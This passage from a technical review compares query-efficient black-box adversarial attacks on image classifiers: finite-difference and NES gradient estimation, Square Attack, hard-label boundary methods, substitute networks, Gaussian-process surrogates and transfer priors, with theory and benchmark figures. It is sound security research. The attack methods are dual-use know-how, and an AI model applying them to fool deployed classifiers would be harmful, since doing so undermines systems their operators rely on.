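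Stone's exponent stays the same inside the much smaller perturbation ball. When ε = 8/255, stretching the ball to the size of the unit cube multiplies derivatives of order α by (16/255)^α, so for α = 2 the errors are about 254 times smaller at every n but fall just as slowly. For infinitely smooth functions, Novak and Woźniakowski note that a small cube "delays" the difficulty. If the cube has edges of length ℓ, at least 2^(d/k) measurements are needed, where k is 2/ℓ rounded up and d/k is rounded down. The perturbation ball has edges of 16/255, so k = 32, and for a CIFAR-10 image the attacker needs at least 2^96 measurements, or about 8 × 10^28. That is far fewer than 10^462 but still infeasible. By the same formula, a budget of 1,000 measurements is too small even for an image with 320 input values.

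Knowing a function's formula does not help if the formula has too many unknown coefficients. Krieg and Ullrich describe a class of functions made only of sines and cosines, with a frequency of −1, 0 or 1 in each coordinate. Just estimating the average of such a function to within 0.7 can take 2^(d−1) exact function values.

### Limits of the bounds

All these results concern the worst function in a class. A function with an independent bump in every cell would be unusual for a trained classifier, so a particular target may still be easy to learn. But the smoothness of f alone is not enough reason to trust a surrogate. Other assumptions lead to other rates. For example, if f depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, the number of combinations can replace d. The theorems also concern the error in estimating f as a whole, whereas an attack needs only one point where f is above zero.

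Another weakness is that rates usually describe what happens as n grows while d stays fixed, whereas an attacker has a small n and a huge d. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression*, for instance, explicitly lets its constants depend on both the smoothness and the dimension. Hidden constants could make the true error smaller than the rate suggests, but those that mathematicians have worked out have tended to make it larger.

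Krieg's bound for exact answers shows this most clearly. It applies when all derivatives up to order α, taken in any direction, are at most 1. Among n samples in the cube there is always an empty ball of radius

R = √d / (5 n^(1/d))

and a bump that fits inside it forces a maximum error of at least R^α/K, where K depends only on α. Once R exceeds 1, the bound stays at 1/K. For d = 100 and n = 1,000, R is 1.87, and it only drops below 1 when n passes 2^100, or about 10^30. Up to that point the guaranteed error does not shrink at all, whereas the rate n^(−2/d) suggested an improvement of 13% from the first thousand queries. For a CIFAR-10 image the corresponding number of samples is about 10^3,209.

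With noisy answers, the classical rate can underestimate the error even in one dimension. Zhu (2021), in *Blessings and curse of smoothness and phase transitions in nonparametric regressions*, found that for functions with α bounded derivatives the rate applies only when n/σ² exceeds about α^(2α+1). For α = 4 and σ = 1, that is 4^9, or 262,144 samples. With 1,000 samples, the mean squared error is about 4/n = 0.004, the same as for fitting a polynomial with four coefficients, while the classical rate gives 0.002. Zhu has only partial results for several dimensions, but they suggest the same problem. Maran and Restelli avoid it by proving guarantees for every finite n, but their method needs α as an input and must fix all its queries in advance.

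The bounds apply to the number of evaluations, not to computing time. Methods that attain the best rate can be impractical. For example, Prasadan and Neykov's proof uses one that searches an infinite tree of candidate functions. The lower bounds hold even for an attacker with unlimited computing power, because comparing every function in the class with the answers would still leave many that fit equally well.

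## The case for doing without a surrogate

The minimax bounds hardly limit an attacker who only wants to know in which direction f increases from the current image. On the first view, if the query budget is too small to learn f, the attacker should use all of it to increase f.

### Measuring slopes

The slope of f at an image x in a direction v, where v has length 1, is approximately

(f(x + δv) − f(x)) / δ

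for a small step δ. This is called a finite difference. Applied to one input value at a time, it gives the whole gradient with the d + 1 queries mentioned earlier.

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built an attack on this principle. They used two queries to measure each slope, one on each side of the image, so a full gradient of the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, which has 268,203 inputs, would have taken 536,406 queries. They therefore measured 128 slopes at a time and changed only those inputs before measuring more. With up to 192,000 slopes per image, or 384,000 queries, they fooled the classifier on 88.9% of images. They also had to restrict the search to a coarse pattern, which they enlarged to fit the image.

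Ilyas and colleagues instead measured slopes along the random patterns mentioned earlier, a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). Each pattern, multiplied by the slope along it, gives an unbiased but very poor estimate of the gradient, so the attacker can average a few dozen estimates and take a step. When the attacker had access to all the probabilities, targeted attacks succeeded on 99.2% of images while changing each input by at most 0.05. According to the study, NES needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO.

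### How good an estimate q queries can buy

Suppose the attacker estimates the gradient at x from slopes measured along q random directions. In *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) judge such an estimate by the squared cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient g, which is 1 if the two are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

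Let the directions u₁, …, u_q have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. The measured slopes g·u₁, …, g·u_q determine the part of g that lies in the space these directions span, and give no information about the rest. The best estimate is the known part,

ĝ = (g·u₁)u₁ + … + (g·u_q)u_q

because anything added outside that space is as likely to point away from g as towards it. If g has length 1, the squared cosine between ĝ and g is (g·u₁)² + … + (g·u_q)².

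Now add further perpendicular directions until there are d of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, all d squares add up to 1. The directions are random, so each square has the same average, 1/d. The expected squared cosine is therefore

q/d

With q = 50, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is 0.016 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the angle is about 83 degrees. For an image with 268,203 inputs, the angle is about 89 degrees, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

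Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) proved in *Prior Convictions* that least squares has the smallest error when the gradient is completely unknown, and that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares when the number of queries q is far below the input dimension d. In that case, using the same query answers differently would improve the estimate little.

### Why a poor estimate is enough

A step along v raises f if the slope in that direction, s, is positive and the step is short enough. Suppose the gradient changes by at most β × t between points a distance t apart. Then a step of length η raises f by at least

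ηs − βη²/2

The best choice is η = s/β, which guarantees a gain of s²/(2β). Since s is the gradient's length times the cosine, the expected gain is q/d of what the exact gradient would guarantee. With 50 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker gets about 1/61 of the gain for about 1/61 of the queries. The guaranteed gain per query is the same for any q, so rough estimates use queries as efficiently as exact ones, and they let the attacker move early and measure again from a better position.

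An attack without a surrogate does even better if f is close to linear inside the perturbation ball, because the rise in f is then proportional to the cosine itself, which is about √(q/d). On a CIFAR-10 image, 1,000 random directions give about 57% of the largest rise possible for a change of the same Euclidean length. On a larger ImageNet image, they give about 6%, compared with 0.2% for a single random direction.

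*Prior Convictions* tested how accurate a gradient has to be. It attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in a single step, moving every input up or down by 0.05. A random 20% of the inputs got the correct sign and the rest got random signs, so about 60% were right in total. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. In the earlier example of a weighted sum with 100,000 inputs, signs of this quality would raise the score by about 140 times the average weight, compared with about twice the average weight for random signs. But measuring a fifth of the slopes one by one would take some 54,000 queries, so practical attacks take many steps with much rougher estimates.

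### What the theory guarantees

Zeroth-order optimisation uses only function values. Its convergence theory is most complete for convex functions, which are shaped like a single bowl. An attacker maximises f, so the results apply if −f is convex, which means f has a single hill.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied methods that query two points per step. For a region of radius R and a function with steepness at most G, the error after k steps is of order

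RG √(d/k)

With gradients, the error after k steps is RG/√k. Without them, reaching a given accuracy takes d times as many steps, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The result still holds with noisy answers, as long as the noise is the same for both answers in a pair. If the attacker gets only one noisy answer at a time, the number of steps can grow with d².

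Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that, for smooth functions and exact answers, the error falls at least as fast as d divided by the total number of queries. If the function also curves by at least a minimum amount everywhere (strong convexity), the error shrinks by a constant factor for every d queries or so. They report a similar penalty, of order d, for the methods that Nesterov and Spokoiny analysed in 2017.

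A factor of d is small compared with the exponential number of queries needed to learn f, but it does not explain how attacks can succeed within 1,000 queries. With 500 pairs of queries in 3,072 dimensions, √(d/k) is about 2.5, so the upper bound on the error exceeds RG, the largest error possible at the centre of the region. The lower bound in Duchi and colleagues doesn't begin to fall until k reaches d. Small budgets must suffice for some other reason, such as a low threshold for success or an objective that is easier to optimise than the theory assumes.

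Neural networks are not convex either, and the guarantees for non-convex functions are much weaker. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proves that a random search on a smooth function eventually reaches points where the gradient is as small as desired. For uniformly random steps, the bound implies that the number of steps needed is proportional to d. A point with a small gradient could be the top of a low hill, or a saddle, where f rises in some directions and falls in others. If f is still negative there, the attack has failed. According to the paper, a much stronger guarantee would require further conditions, and one of the proof's assumptions does not directly hold for the steps Square Attack uses.

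### Keeping whatever helps

*NATTACK* (2019) found that the performance of gradient estimation with NES varied between networks, probably because some are not smooth enough for stable estimates. Random search avoids this problem. The attacker makes a random change, queries the result, and keeps the change only if f rises. Every query tests a candidate adversarial example, so none is used only for measurement. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists random search and gradient estimation as the two common approaches to score-based attacks.

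Square Attack randomly changes one square patch of the image at a time, moving each colour in the patch to the upper or lower limit of the perturbation ball. The patches shrink as the search proceeds. Because these changes are far larger than finite-difference steps, the attack can make progress even where the local gradient is misleading, as it is in some defended networks. SimBA, another random search from 2019, takes one direction at a time from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds it to the image or subtracts it. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA's changes are small and that later steps cannot undo a bad one.

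### Following the boundary with labels alone

With hard-label access, queries near the original image are nearly useless, so boundary methods start from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as a very noisy copy of the original. The attacker moves this image towards the original until the label is about to flip, a point that binary search can find. Labels are informative around this point, so many attacks send a batch of small random changes to it, note which ones flip the label, and estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. They then step in that direction and repeat.

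Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, trace these ingredients to research on digital watermarks from 1997 onwards. They object to estimating gradients because the altered image gets no closer to the original in the meantime. SurFree uses no queries for this. It picks a random plane through the original image and the current boundary point, and treats the boundary within that plane as a straight line. The point on that line closest to the original is the foot of the perpendicular from the original, so it lies on the circle whose diameter joins the original to the current boundary point. As the attacker moves round the circle from the boundary point, the label flips back to the original label at exactly this closest point. The attacker finds it with a few trial points and a binary search, then tries another plane.

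Maho and co-authors compared the attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier for ImageNet, counting a success when the straight-line distance from the original was at most 10, a typical change of about 2.6% of the range per input. With 500 queries, SurFree succeeded on 44% of images, while QEBA, the best of three gradient-estimating attacks, succeeded on 32%. With 2,000 queries, the rates were 73% and 69%. From about 3,750 queries, QEBA produced smaller changes than SurFree on average, so estimating gradients was the better choice only when the attacker could make several thousand queries.

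*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) saves queries in another way. To tell which of two directions reaches the boundary sooner, an attacker only needs to find a distance at which one direction flips the label and the other does not. This takes about four queries per pair, compared with about ten for a precise binary search.

### From hundreds of thousands of queries to hundreds

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveyed 20 black-box attacks and warned that results from different conditions often cannot be compared. The table lists untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, a useful yardstick because researchers have attacked it for years. Chen and colleagues measured ZOO, and *Prior Convictions* measured NES and a successor called Bandits. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) measured SimBA, Square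 Attack and its own attack, RIBA. The ADBA figures are from Wang and colleagues. All attacks except ZOO had a budget of 10,000 queries, and in the last four rows each input could change by at most 0.05.

| Attack | Introduced | Access | Average queries when successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 2017 | Scores | Up to 384,000 allowed (average not given) | 88.9% |
| NES | 2018 | Scores | 1,735 | 77.8% |
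| Bandits | 2018 | Scores | 1,117 | 95.4% |
| SimBA | 2019 | Scores | 1,567 | 84.8% |
| Square Attack | 2019 | Scores | 221 | 99.6% |
| ADBA | 2025 | Label only | 377 | 99.8% |
| RIBA | 2026 | Scores | 239 | 99.2% |

Bandits improved on NES by using the fact that gradients change little from one step to the next (their cosine similarity is about 0.9) and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. On the images that NES could also attack successfully, Bandits needed only 703 queries on average.

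Query counts fell even more steeply for hard-label attacks. According to Maho and colleagues, one of the first, from 2018, needed about a million queries per ImageNet image, and its successors needed tens of thousands and then thousands. Across six ImageNet classifiers, ADBA averaged between 198 and 686 queries and succeeded on at least 99.5% of images. With a budget of 1,000 queries, it succeeded on about 90%. These query counts are well below the thousands that *Random Logit Scaling* gives as typical for hard-label attacks.

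On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Krone and colleagues found that Square Attack fooled a ResNet-18 on every image, using 147 queries on average. RIBA needed 107, but it is not a pure example of the first view, because it fits a very small neural network to the target's outputs as it runs. They also ran RIBA on 100 images against a network trained to resist adversarial examples. It succeeded on 18%, the same share as a white-box attack that took up to 10,000 steps with exact gradients, so RIBA's lack of access to the gradient evidently does not explain its failure on the other 82%.

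### What these attacks leave unused

The main objection to these attacks is that they start almost from scratch on every image, although other networks have already been trained to recognise the same objects. The proof that NES is nearly optimal assumes that nothing is known about the gradient, but *Prior Convictions* itself stresses that real gradients are partly predictable. A surrogate network can supply a likely direction without querying the target, as in the attack by Cheng, Miao and colleagues that needed fewer than 20 queries.

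Defenders of attacks without a surrogate reply that these attacks don't depend on the target resembling another model. Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with attacks on a substitute network trained on the target's outputs. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded about 97% of the time and the substitute attacks between 5% and 11%, even though the substitute had the same architecture as the target. These were early transfer methods, and the substitute started from only 150 images, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a well-trained surrogate would perform today. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that query counts leave out the computation needed to train substitutes, which is particularly large for ImageNet.

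However, the most efficient of these attacks rely on assumptions about the target. Square Attack starts with vertical stripes because its designers had found that convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, were especially sensitive to them. In Krone and colleagues' tests, its median query count was 31 on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, but 102 on ViT-B/16, which uses a different architecture called a transformer. RIBA, which has no such starting pattern, had medians of 66 and 79 on the same two models. Some of Square Attack's efficiency therefore comes from what its designers had learned by attacking other networks.

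## The case for learning a surrogate from queries

Attacks without a surrogate mostly use each answer once. The attacker uses a measured slope or a rejected patch to choose the next step, then discards it, although it also contains information about f at nearby images. On the second view, an attacker with few queries should fit a model to all the answers so far and search that model, without using target queries, before querying the target again.

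The minimax bounds seem to rule out learning a useful surrogate this way, since no method can learn an arbitrary smooth f across the perturbation ball from a thousand queries. Proponents reply that the surrogate only needs to be accurate where the attack goes, such as along a short path from the original image or near the boundary between two labels. Papernot and colleagues designed their method to approximate the target's decision boundaries with few queries, not to maximize the surrogate's accuracy. Whether this works depends mainly on how the attacker chooses the queries.

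### Training a substitute network

Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only labels and has no large collection of labelled images. The attacker gathers a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit from 0 to 9, asks the target to label them, and trains a substitute network on the result. For each image x in the set, the attacker then creates a new one:

x + λ × sign(∇F(x))

Here F is the substitute's score for the label that the target gave x. The formula moves every input value by λ (0.1 in most of the experiments) in the direction that raises this score. The attacker queries the target for labels for the new images, retrains the substitute and repeats. The idea is that new examples help the substitute most in the directions in which its output changes fastest.

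Substitutes trained by querying the target with random Gaussian noise failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble the images the target was built for.

Each round doubles the set, so n seed images lead to n × 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, which picks a fixed number κ of images at random in each round and creates new images only from those. If this starts after σ ordinary rounds, the total is

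n × 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries. Sampling made the substitutes somewhat less accurate, but reversing the sign of λ every few rounds more than offset this loss when the target was a neural network. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that a substitute for such a target agreed with it on 83% of test images with both techniques and 78% with neither.

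The attack became well known because it worked on commercial services. The researchers uploaded handwritten digits to three platforms, which trained classifiers on them without revealing the details. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits. Amazon's mislabelled 96.19% and Google's 88.94%, both after 800 queries and with a logistic regression substitute, a much simpler model than a neural network. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the images had only 784 inputs, and each input could change by 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10. Amazon's documentation also indicated that its classifier was itself a logistic regression.

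The experiments support the claim that a surrogate can be useful without being accurate. One substitute for MetaMind's classifier started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. It labelled only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with 81% for a substitute that started from 150 standard test images, but its adversarial examples fooled the target 78.72% of the time. On traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71% accuracy.

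These query counts are not comparable with those in the previous section, because the attacker queries the target only while training the substitute and can then use the substitute on any number of images. With 800 queries to Amazon's classifier, the attacker trained a substitute and used it to alter 10,000 images of digits, an average of 0.08 queries per image.

### Generating images near the boundary

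This kind of substitute does much worse on photographs. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) tested the 2016 method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers and found that it fooled them on only 18% to 34% of images. Moraffah and Liu argue that a substitute trained on limited data puts the boundaries in the wrong places, so an example that crosses the substitute's boundary may not cross the target's.

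One proposal is a generative surrogate, a network that produces images instead of classifying them. It takes random numbers and a class label as input, and is trained to produce realistic images of that class that the target would nearly assign to another class. Another term in the training objective spreads these images over the boundaries with all the other classes. Training requires gradients that the target does not reveal, so an ordinary substitute trained on the target's answers supplies them.

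To attack a photograph, the attacker searches for the closest generated image of another class and uses it if it is within the permitted distance. This takes no further queries. The method succeeded on 88.8% to 99.7% of images in untargeted attacks.

On the CIFAR-10 classifier VGG-16, the 2016 method succeeded on 18.1% of images when the target returned probabilities. An ordinary substitute trained on the generator's images succeeded on 73.9%, and the full method on 92.3%. Most of the improvement came with better training images, which fits the view that the choice of queries matters most.

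However, training the generative surrogate used a million queries, as did the methods it was compared with. Square Attack averaged 147 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 classifier, so a million queries could attack about 6,800 images directly. A generative surrogate saves queries only for an attacker with more images than that. With 250,000 queries, it still matched the best ordinary substitutes, but that is far beyond the budgets of a few hundred or a thousand considered here.

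### How a Gaussian process predicts

An attacker with one image and a small budget can fit a Gaussian process instead of a network. Before any queries, the attacker chooses a prior mean μ (usually a constant, though Cheng and colleagues use a surrogate network's loss) and a covariance function k(a, b), which specifies how closely the values of f at images a and b should be related. Let X be the images queried so far and y the answers. If the answers are exact, the prediction at a new image x has mean and variance

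m(x) = μ + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − μ)

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

where K is the matrix of covariances between the queried images. Multiplying by K⁻¹ prevents double counting, since two queries at nearly the same image provide little more information than one. The variance depends on where the queries were, but not on the answers.

The attacks below all use the Matérn-5/2 covariance function. It gives a correlation of about 0.83 at half a length scale, 0.52 at one length scale and 0.03 at three.

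Suppose the prior mean is −2, the prior variance is 1, and the only query so far returned −1. For an image whose correlation with the queried image is c, the formulas give a mean of −2 + c and a variance of 1 − c². With c = 0.8, the prediction is −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. With c = 0.1, it is −1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.995, almost the same as before the query.

### Choosing the next query

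The attacker now needs a rule that turns the mean and variance into a choice, called an acquisition function. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which f(x) would exceed the best answer so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the best answer is b, s is the standard deviation at x and z = (m − b)/s, it equals

(m − b) Φ(z) + s φ(z)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard bell curve.

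In the example, b = −1, and the expected improvement is 0.15 at the closely related image and 0.10 at the distant one, so the attacker stays near the first query. If the first answer had been −3, below the prior mean, the expected improvements would have been 0.35 and 1.00, and the attacker would have moved away.

Shukla and colleagues start with five random queries. In each round they fit the Gaussian process, including its length scales, to all the answers so far. A standard optimiser then finds the point with the highest expected improvement, which they query next. They search over coarse patterns instead of full images because the method becomes slow and ineffective with the hundreds of thousands of inputs in an ImageNet photograph.

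### The early attacks at low budgets

Earlier work had used Bayesian optimisation against a spam filter with 57 inputs and against classifiers of handwritten digits. Shukla and colleagues applied it to ImageNet in 2019. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) extended it to targets that return only labels. The table compares each version with the attack the researchers considered state of the art at the time. Each input could change by at most 0.05.

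| Classifier | Bayesian optimisation, scores, 200 queries | Parsimonious, scores, 200 queries | Bayesian optimisation, labels, 1,000 queries | Sign-OPT, labels, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 72.3% | 67.5% | 10.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 81.6% | 70.8% | 44.3% | 7.5% |
| VGG-16 | 63.0% | 60.2% | 78.5% | 15.9% |

When the attacker could see the model's scores, Bayesian optimisation succeeded only slightly more often than Parsimonious, a local search without a surrogate, except on Inception-v3. But its successful attacks took 13 to 22 queries on average, compared with 79 to 84 for Parsimonious. With budgets above 1,000 queries, Parsimonious and Bandits both did better than Bayesian optimisation.

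The median successful attack took six queries on each of the three classifiers. The first five queries were random, so at least half of the successes came by the first query chosen with the model. A Gaussian process fitted to five answers can capture very little about f, so these successes are weak evidence that the surrogate was accurate.

The hard-label results raise the same doubt more strongly. Shukla and colleagues set f to −1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong, so every query before success returns the same value. These values give the attacker no reason to prefer one unexplored region to another. Only the surrogate's uncertainty varies, and this just keeps new queries away from old ones.

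The coarse patterns explain part of the Bayesian attack's advantage. In a test on ResNet-50 that limited the straight-line distance to 20, Sign-OPT succeeded on 43.5% of images and the Bayesian attack on 66.7%. Restricting Sign-OPT to the same kind of smooth patterns raised its success rate to 56.0%, which closed slightly more than half of the gap without a surrogate. ADBA, a later hard-label attack that also has no surrogate, succeeded on about 90% of ImageNet images with 1,000 queries.

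In *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020) tried to make the surrogate better suited to many dimensions. They shrank a CIFAR-10 perturbation from 3,072 numbers to, for example, 192, but that is still large for a Gaussian process, which people usually apply to problems with 20 dimensions or fewer. One version of their attack therefore assumes that f is a sum of functions that each depend on a few of the numbers.

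The attacker does not know which numbers belong together, so Ru and colleagues choose the grouping that makes the answers received so far most probable. They choose the size of the coarse pattern the same way. Their targeted attacks needed two to five times fewer queries than earlier methods for a comparable success rate.

### Using the model for its slope

More recent methods use the Gaussian process to estimate a gradient instead of predicting f across the ball. Differentiating the mean gives an estimate of the gradient at the current image, with its own uncertainty. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) first sends five queries chosen to reduce this uncertainty as much as possible, then takes up to 30 steps, querying the target and updating the model after each.

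The direction of each step depends on how much f is expected to rise, given that it rises. Suppose the estimated slope is 2 in one direction and 0.2 in another, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Both directions have a 97.7% chance of increasing f, so a method that maximises this chance ranks them equally. The expected slope, given that it is positive, is about 2.05 in the first direction and 0.21 in the second.

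GRAPE needed 216 queries on average to fool a digit classifier and 341 to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation needed 1,589 and 2,563, only about a fifth fewer than random search. Modelling the whole ball therefore helped little, as the covering argument would suggest. The same kind of model helped much more when the attacker used it to find a direction.

Suwandi and Yin compared GRAPE only with random search and other Bayesian methods, so their results do not show that it beats attacks without a surrogate. They let each CIFAR-10 input change by 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255, and Square Attack needed fewer queries than GRAPE even with the stricter limit. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence for the second view. They tested a Gaussian-process attack without a surrogate network, and it needed only 81 to 93 queries on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

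### Contract and Conquer

In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train a new surrogate network for each image they attack. They also prove that an attack of this kind will succeed. They propose using the method to show that a model is not robust, for instance when checking whether it meets a regulatory standard.

The attacker takes 10,000 images from a separate collection, keeps the 299 closest to the original x₀, and has the target classify them. The attacker then trains a small network, the surrogate, on these answers and x₀, uses its gradients to find an altered image z₁ that fools the surrogate, and sends z₁ to the target. If the target makes the same mistake, the attack has succeeded.

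If not, the attacker adds z₁ and the target's output to the training data and retrains the surrogate. The next search covers a smaller cube centred on z₁, excluding any part outside the original perturbation ball. The cube's radius is t times the distance between the last two candidates, where t is slightly below 1. The attacker repeats this after every failure.

Chistyakova and Pautov attacked 100 images in each of eight tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with budgets of 500 queries, or 300 in the two tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. The attack succeeded on every image. It uses nearly the whole budget because it continues searching for a smaller change after it succeeds, so the size of the change is more useful to compare than the number of queries. On the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, with access only to labels, the largest change to any input averaged 0.153, compared with 0.180 for GeoDA,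 the best rival by this measure.

These results are impressive for such small budgets, but some details are puzzling. The average change was 0.153, although the stated radius of the search region is 0.125. Square Attack succeeded on only 26% of images against a vision transformer, yet Krone and colleagues found that its successful attacks on a similar model took a median of 102 queries. Square Attack may therefore have been a weak baseline here.

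### How far the guarantee goes

The guarantee limits the number of rounds to about

(ln δ + ln γ − ln ε) / |ln t|

Here δ is the radius of the initial search region and γ is the fastest rate at which any surrogate's output can change. In this formula, ε measures confidence, not the size of the perturbation. On every training image, the surrogate must agree with the target and give its top class a lead of more than 2ε over the next.

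The experiments used t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125. If we assume γ = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the limit is

(−2.08 + 6.91 + 2.30) / 0.01005 ≈ 710 rounds

At one query per round, this exceeds the budgets of 300 to 500 queries, even without counting the initial training set. In the tests with 500 queries, the stated training set leaves about 200 for the attack. The implementation produces ten candidates per round, so querying all of them would allow only about 20 rounds. With these values, the guarantee does not explain why the attack succeeded every time.

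A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes the attacker fools the surrogate in every round. The proof in the appendix shows how much depends on this:

1. The search region shrinks each time, so the distance between the candidates zⱼ₋₁ and zⱼ is at most tʲ⁻¹δ. Eventually it falls below ε/γ.
2. The surrogate's outputs then differ by less than ε between the two candidates. Its lead at zⱼ₋₁ is more than 2ε, so it must give both the same label.
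3. The earlier candidate zⱼ₋₁ is in the training data, so the surrogate's label for it is the target's label.
4. By assumption, zⱼ fools the surrogate, so this shared label is wrong. The target must therefore have mislabelled zⱼ₋₁.

Now suppose the target labels every image in the perturbation ball correctly. Steps 1 to 3 still hold as long as the attacker keeps finding candidates, but the shared label is now the correct one. No candidate that close to zⱼ₋₁ can fool the surrogate, so the assumption behind step 4 fails. The proof therefore shows only that, within the stated number of rounds, either the target makes a mistake or the attack on the surrogate fails.

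Chistyakova and Pautov describe the assumption as verifiable in practice and list reducing its influence as future work. An attacker can check in each round whether the surrogate was fooled, but cannot know beforehand that this will continue. A failed attack does not prove that the target is robust, because the search region shrinks around earlier candidates and may exclude an adversarial example elsewhere in the ball. An auditor whose attack succeeds has proved that the model can be fooled, and does not need the theorem to show this.

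## The case for a surrogate trained elsewhere

An attacker who fits a model only to the target's outputs starts with almost no knowledge of f. But anyone can download networks trained to recognise the same kinds of objects as the target, and these networks already encode a great deal about images. On the third view, such a network supplies most of the information the attacker needs, and the attacker uses queries only to correct it.

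With a surrogate, the estimation bounds apply to the residual f − f′ instead of f, where f′ is the surrogate network's loss. The attacker can compute f′ for any image without querying the target, so only the residual is unknown. By the covering count, one query is enough to learn a function to within η if the function changes by no more than η between the original image and the edge of the perturbation ball. A surrogate can therefore let the attacker learn a steep f from few queries, even if f′ is far too high or too low, as long as its error is about the same throughout the ball.

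Few surrogates are that accurate, and if the residual can change by more than η, the worst-case number of queries again grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But an attacker who only wants a direction in which f increases can use a much less accurate surrogate.

### What a surrogate's gradient is worth

Suppose an image has 268,203 inputs and the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true one is 0.05. The angle between them is about 87 degrees, so the surrogate's gradient looks almost useless. However, q random directions give an expected squared cosine of only q/d. To match the surrogate, the attacker would need

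q = 0.05² × 268,203 ≈ 670

random queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs, the same cosine is worth only about eight queries, because random directions are less bad there.

Once the attacker knows f at the current image, one more query measures the slope along the surrogate's gradient. If the slope is negative, the attacker moves the opposite way, so a cosine of −0.05 is just as useful. Cheng, Wu and Zhu also worked out what happens when the attacker adds q random directions perpendicular to the surrogate's gradient. If the surrogate's cosine is c, the expected squared cosine of the combined estimate is

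c² + (1 − c²) × q/(d − 1)

In the example, 50 random directions raise it from 0.0025 to 0.0027. Without the surrogate, they would give 0.0002. The formula's value never falls below q/d, so a useless surrogate adds only one query per step to the attack.

### Mixing the surrogate with random directions

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, introduced an attack called P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free). It measures slopes along directions of the form

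u = √λ v + √(1 − λ) ξ

where v is the direction of the surrogate's gradient and ξ is a random direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The attacker multiplies each u by its slope and averages the results. A larger λ tilts the directions more towards the surrogate.

The best λ increases with the surrogate's cosine, c, and decreases with the number of queries per step, q. If c² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2), where d is the number of inputs, the best λ is 1, and P-RGF uses the surrogate's gradient without sending any of the q queries. For q = 50, this requires a cosine of at least about 0.019 with 268,203 inputs, or about 0.18 with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

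To choose λ, the attacker must estimate c, the slope along v divided by the length of the true gradient. One query gives the slope. For the length, P-RGF measures the slopes along ten random directions and averages their squares, which estimates the squared length divided by d. The length changes slowly, so P-RGF measures it only once every ten steps.

On ImageNet, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and changes of at most 0.05 per input, P-RGF fooled Inception-v3 on 93.8% of images, using 979 queries on average. The same attack with random directions succeeded on 94.4% but needed 1,565 queries. Fixing λ, the weight given to the surrogate, at 0.5 saved no queries and reduced the success rate to 85.4%. The surrogate helped most at the start of an attack, because its gradient became less like the target's as the image changed.

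Despite these savings, P-RGF was not the most efficient attack. Cheng, Miao and colleagues later tested an improved version that used coarse patterns, with a budget of 1,000 queries. It fooled MobileNet-v2 on 87.5% of images, using 162 queries on average. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate network, succeeded on 97.8% and averaged 95 queries. The two attacks were about equal on Inception-v3.

### Restricting, correcting and compressing the search

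*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) searches only along the gradients of several surrogate networks. At each step the attacker picks one network at random, computes its gradient, and uses two queries to decide how far to move the current estimate along it. The true gradient may lie mostly outside the space these gradients span, so the attacker randomly switches off parts of the networks to get more directions from them. Adding random directions instead did not help much.

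On Inception-v3, Subspace Attack needed 462 queries on average and failed on 1.1% of images, while Bandits, which has no surrogate, needed 887 and failed on 4.2%. Yan and colleagues also report that Subspace Attack works with surrogates trained on a small dataset that shares no images with the target's training data.

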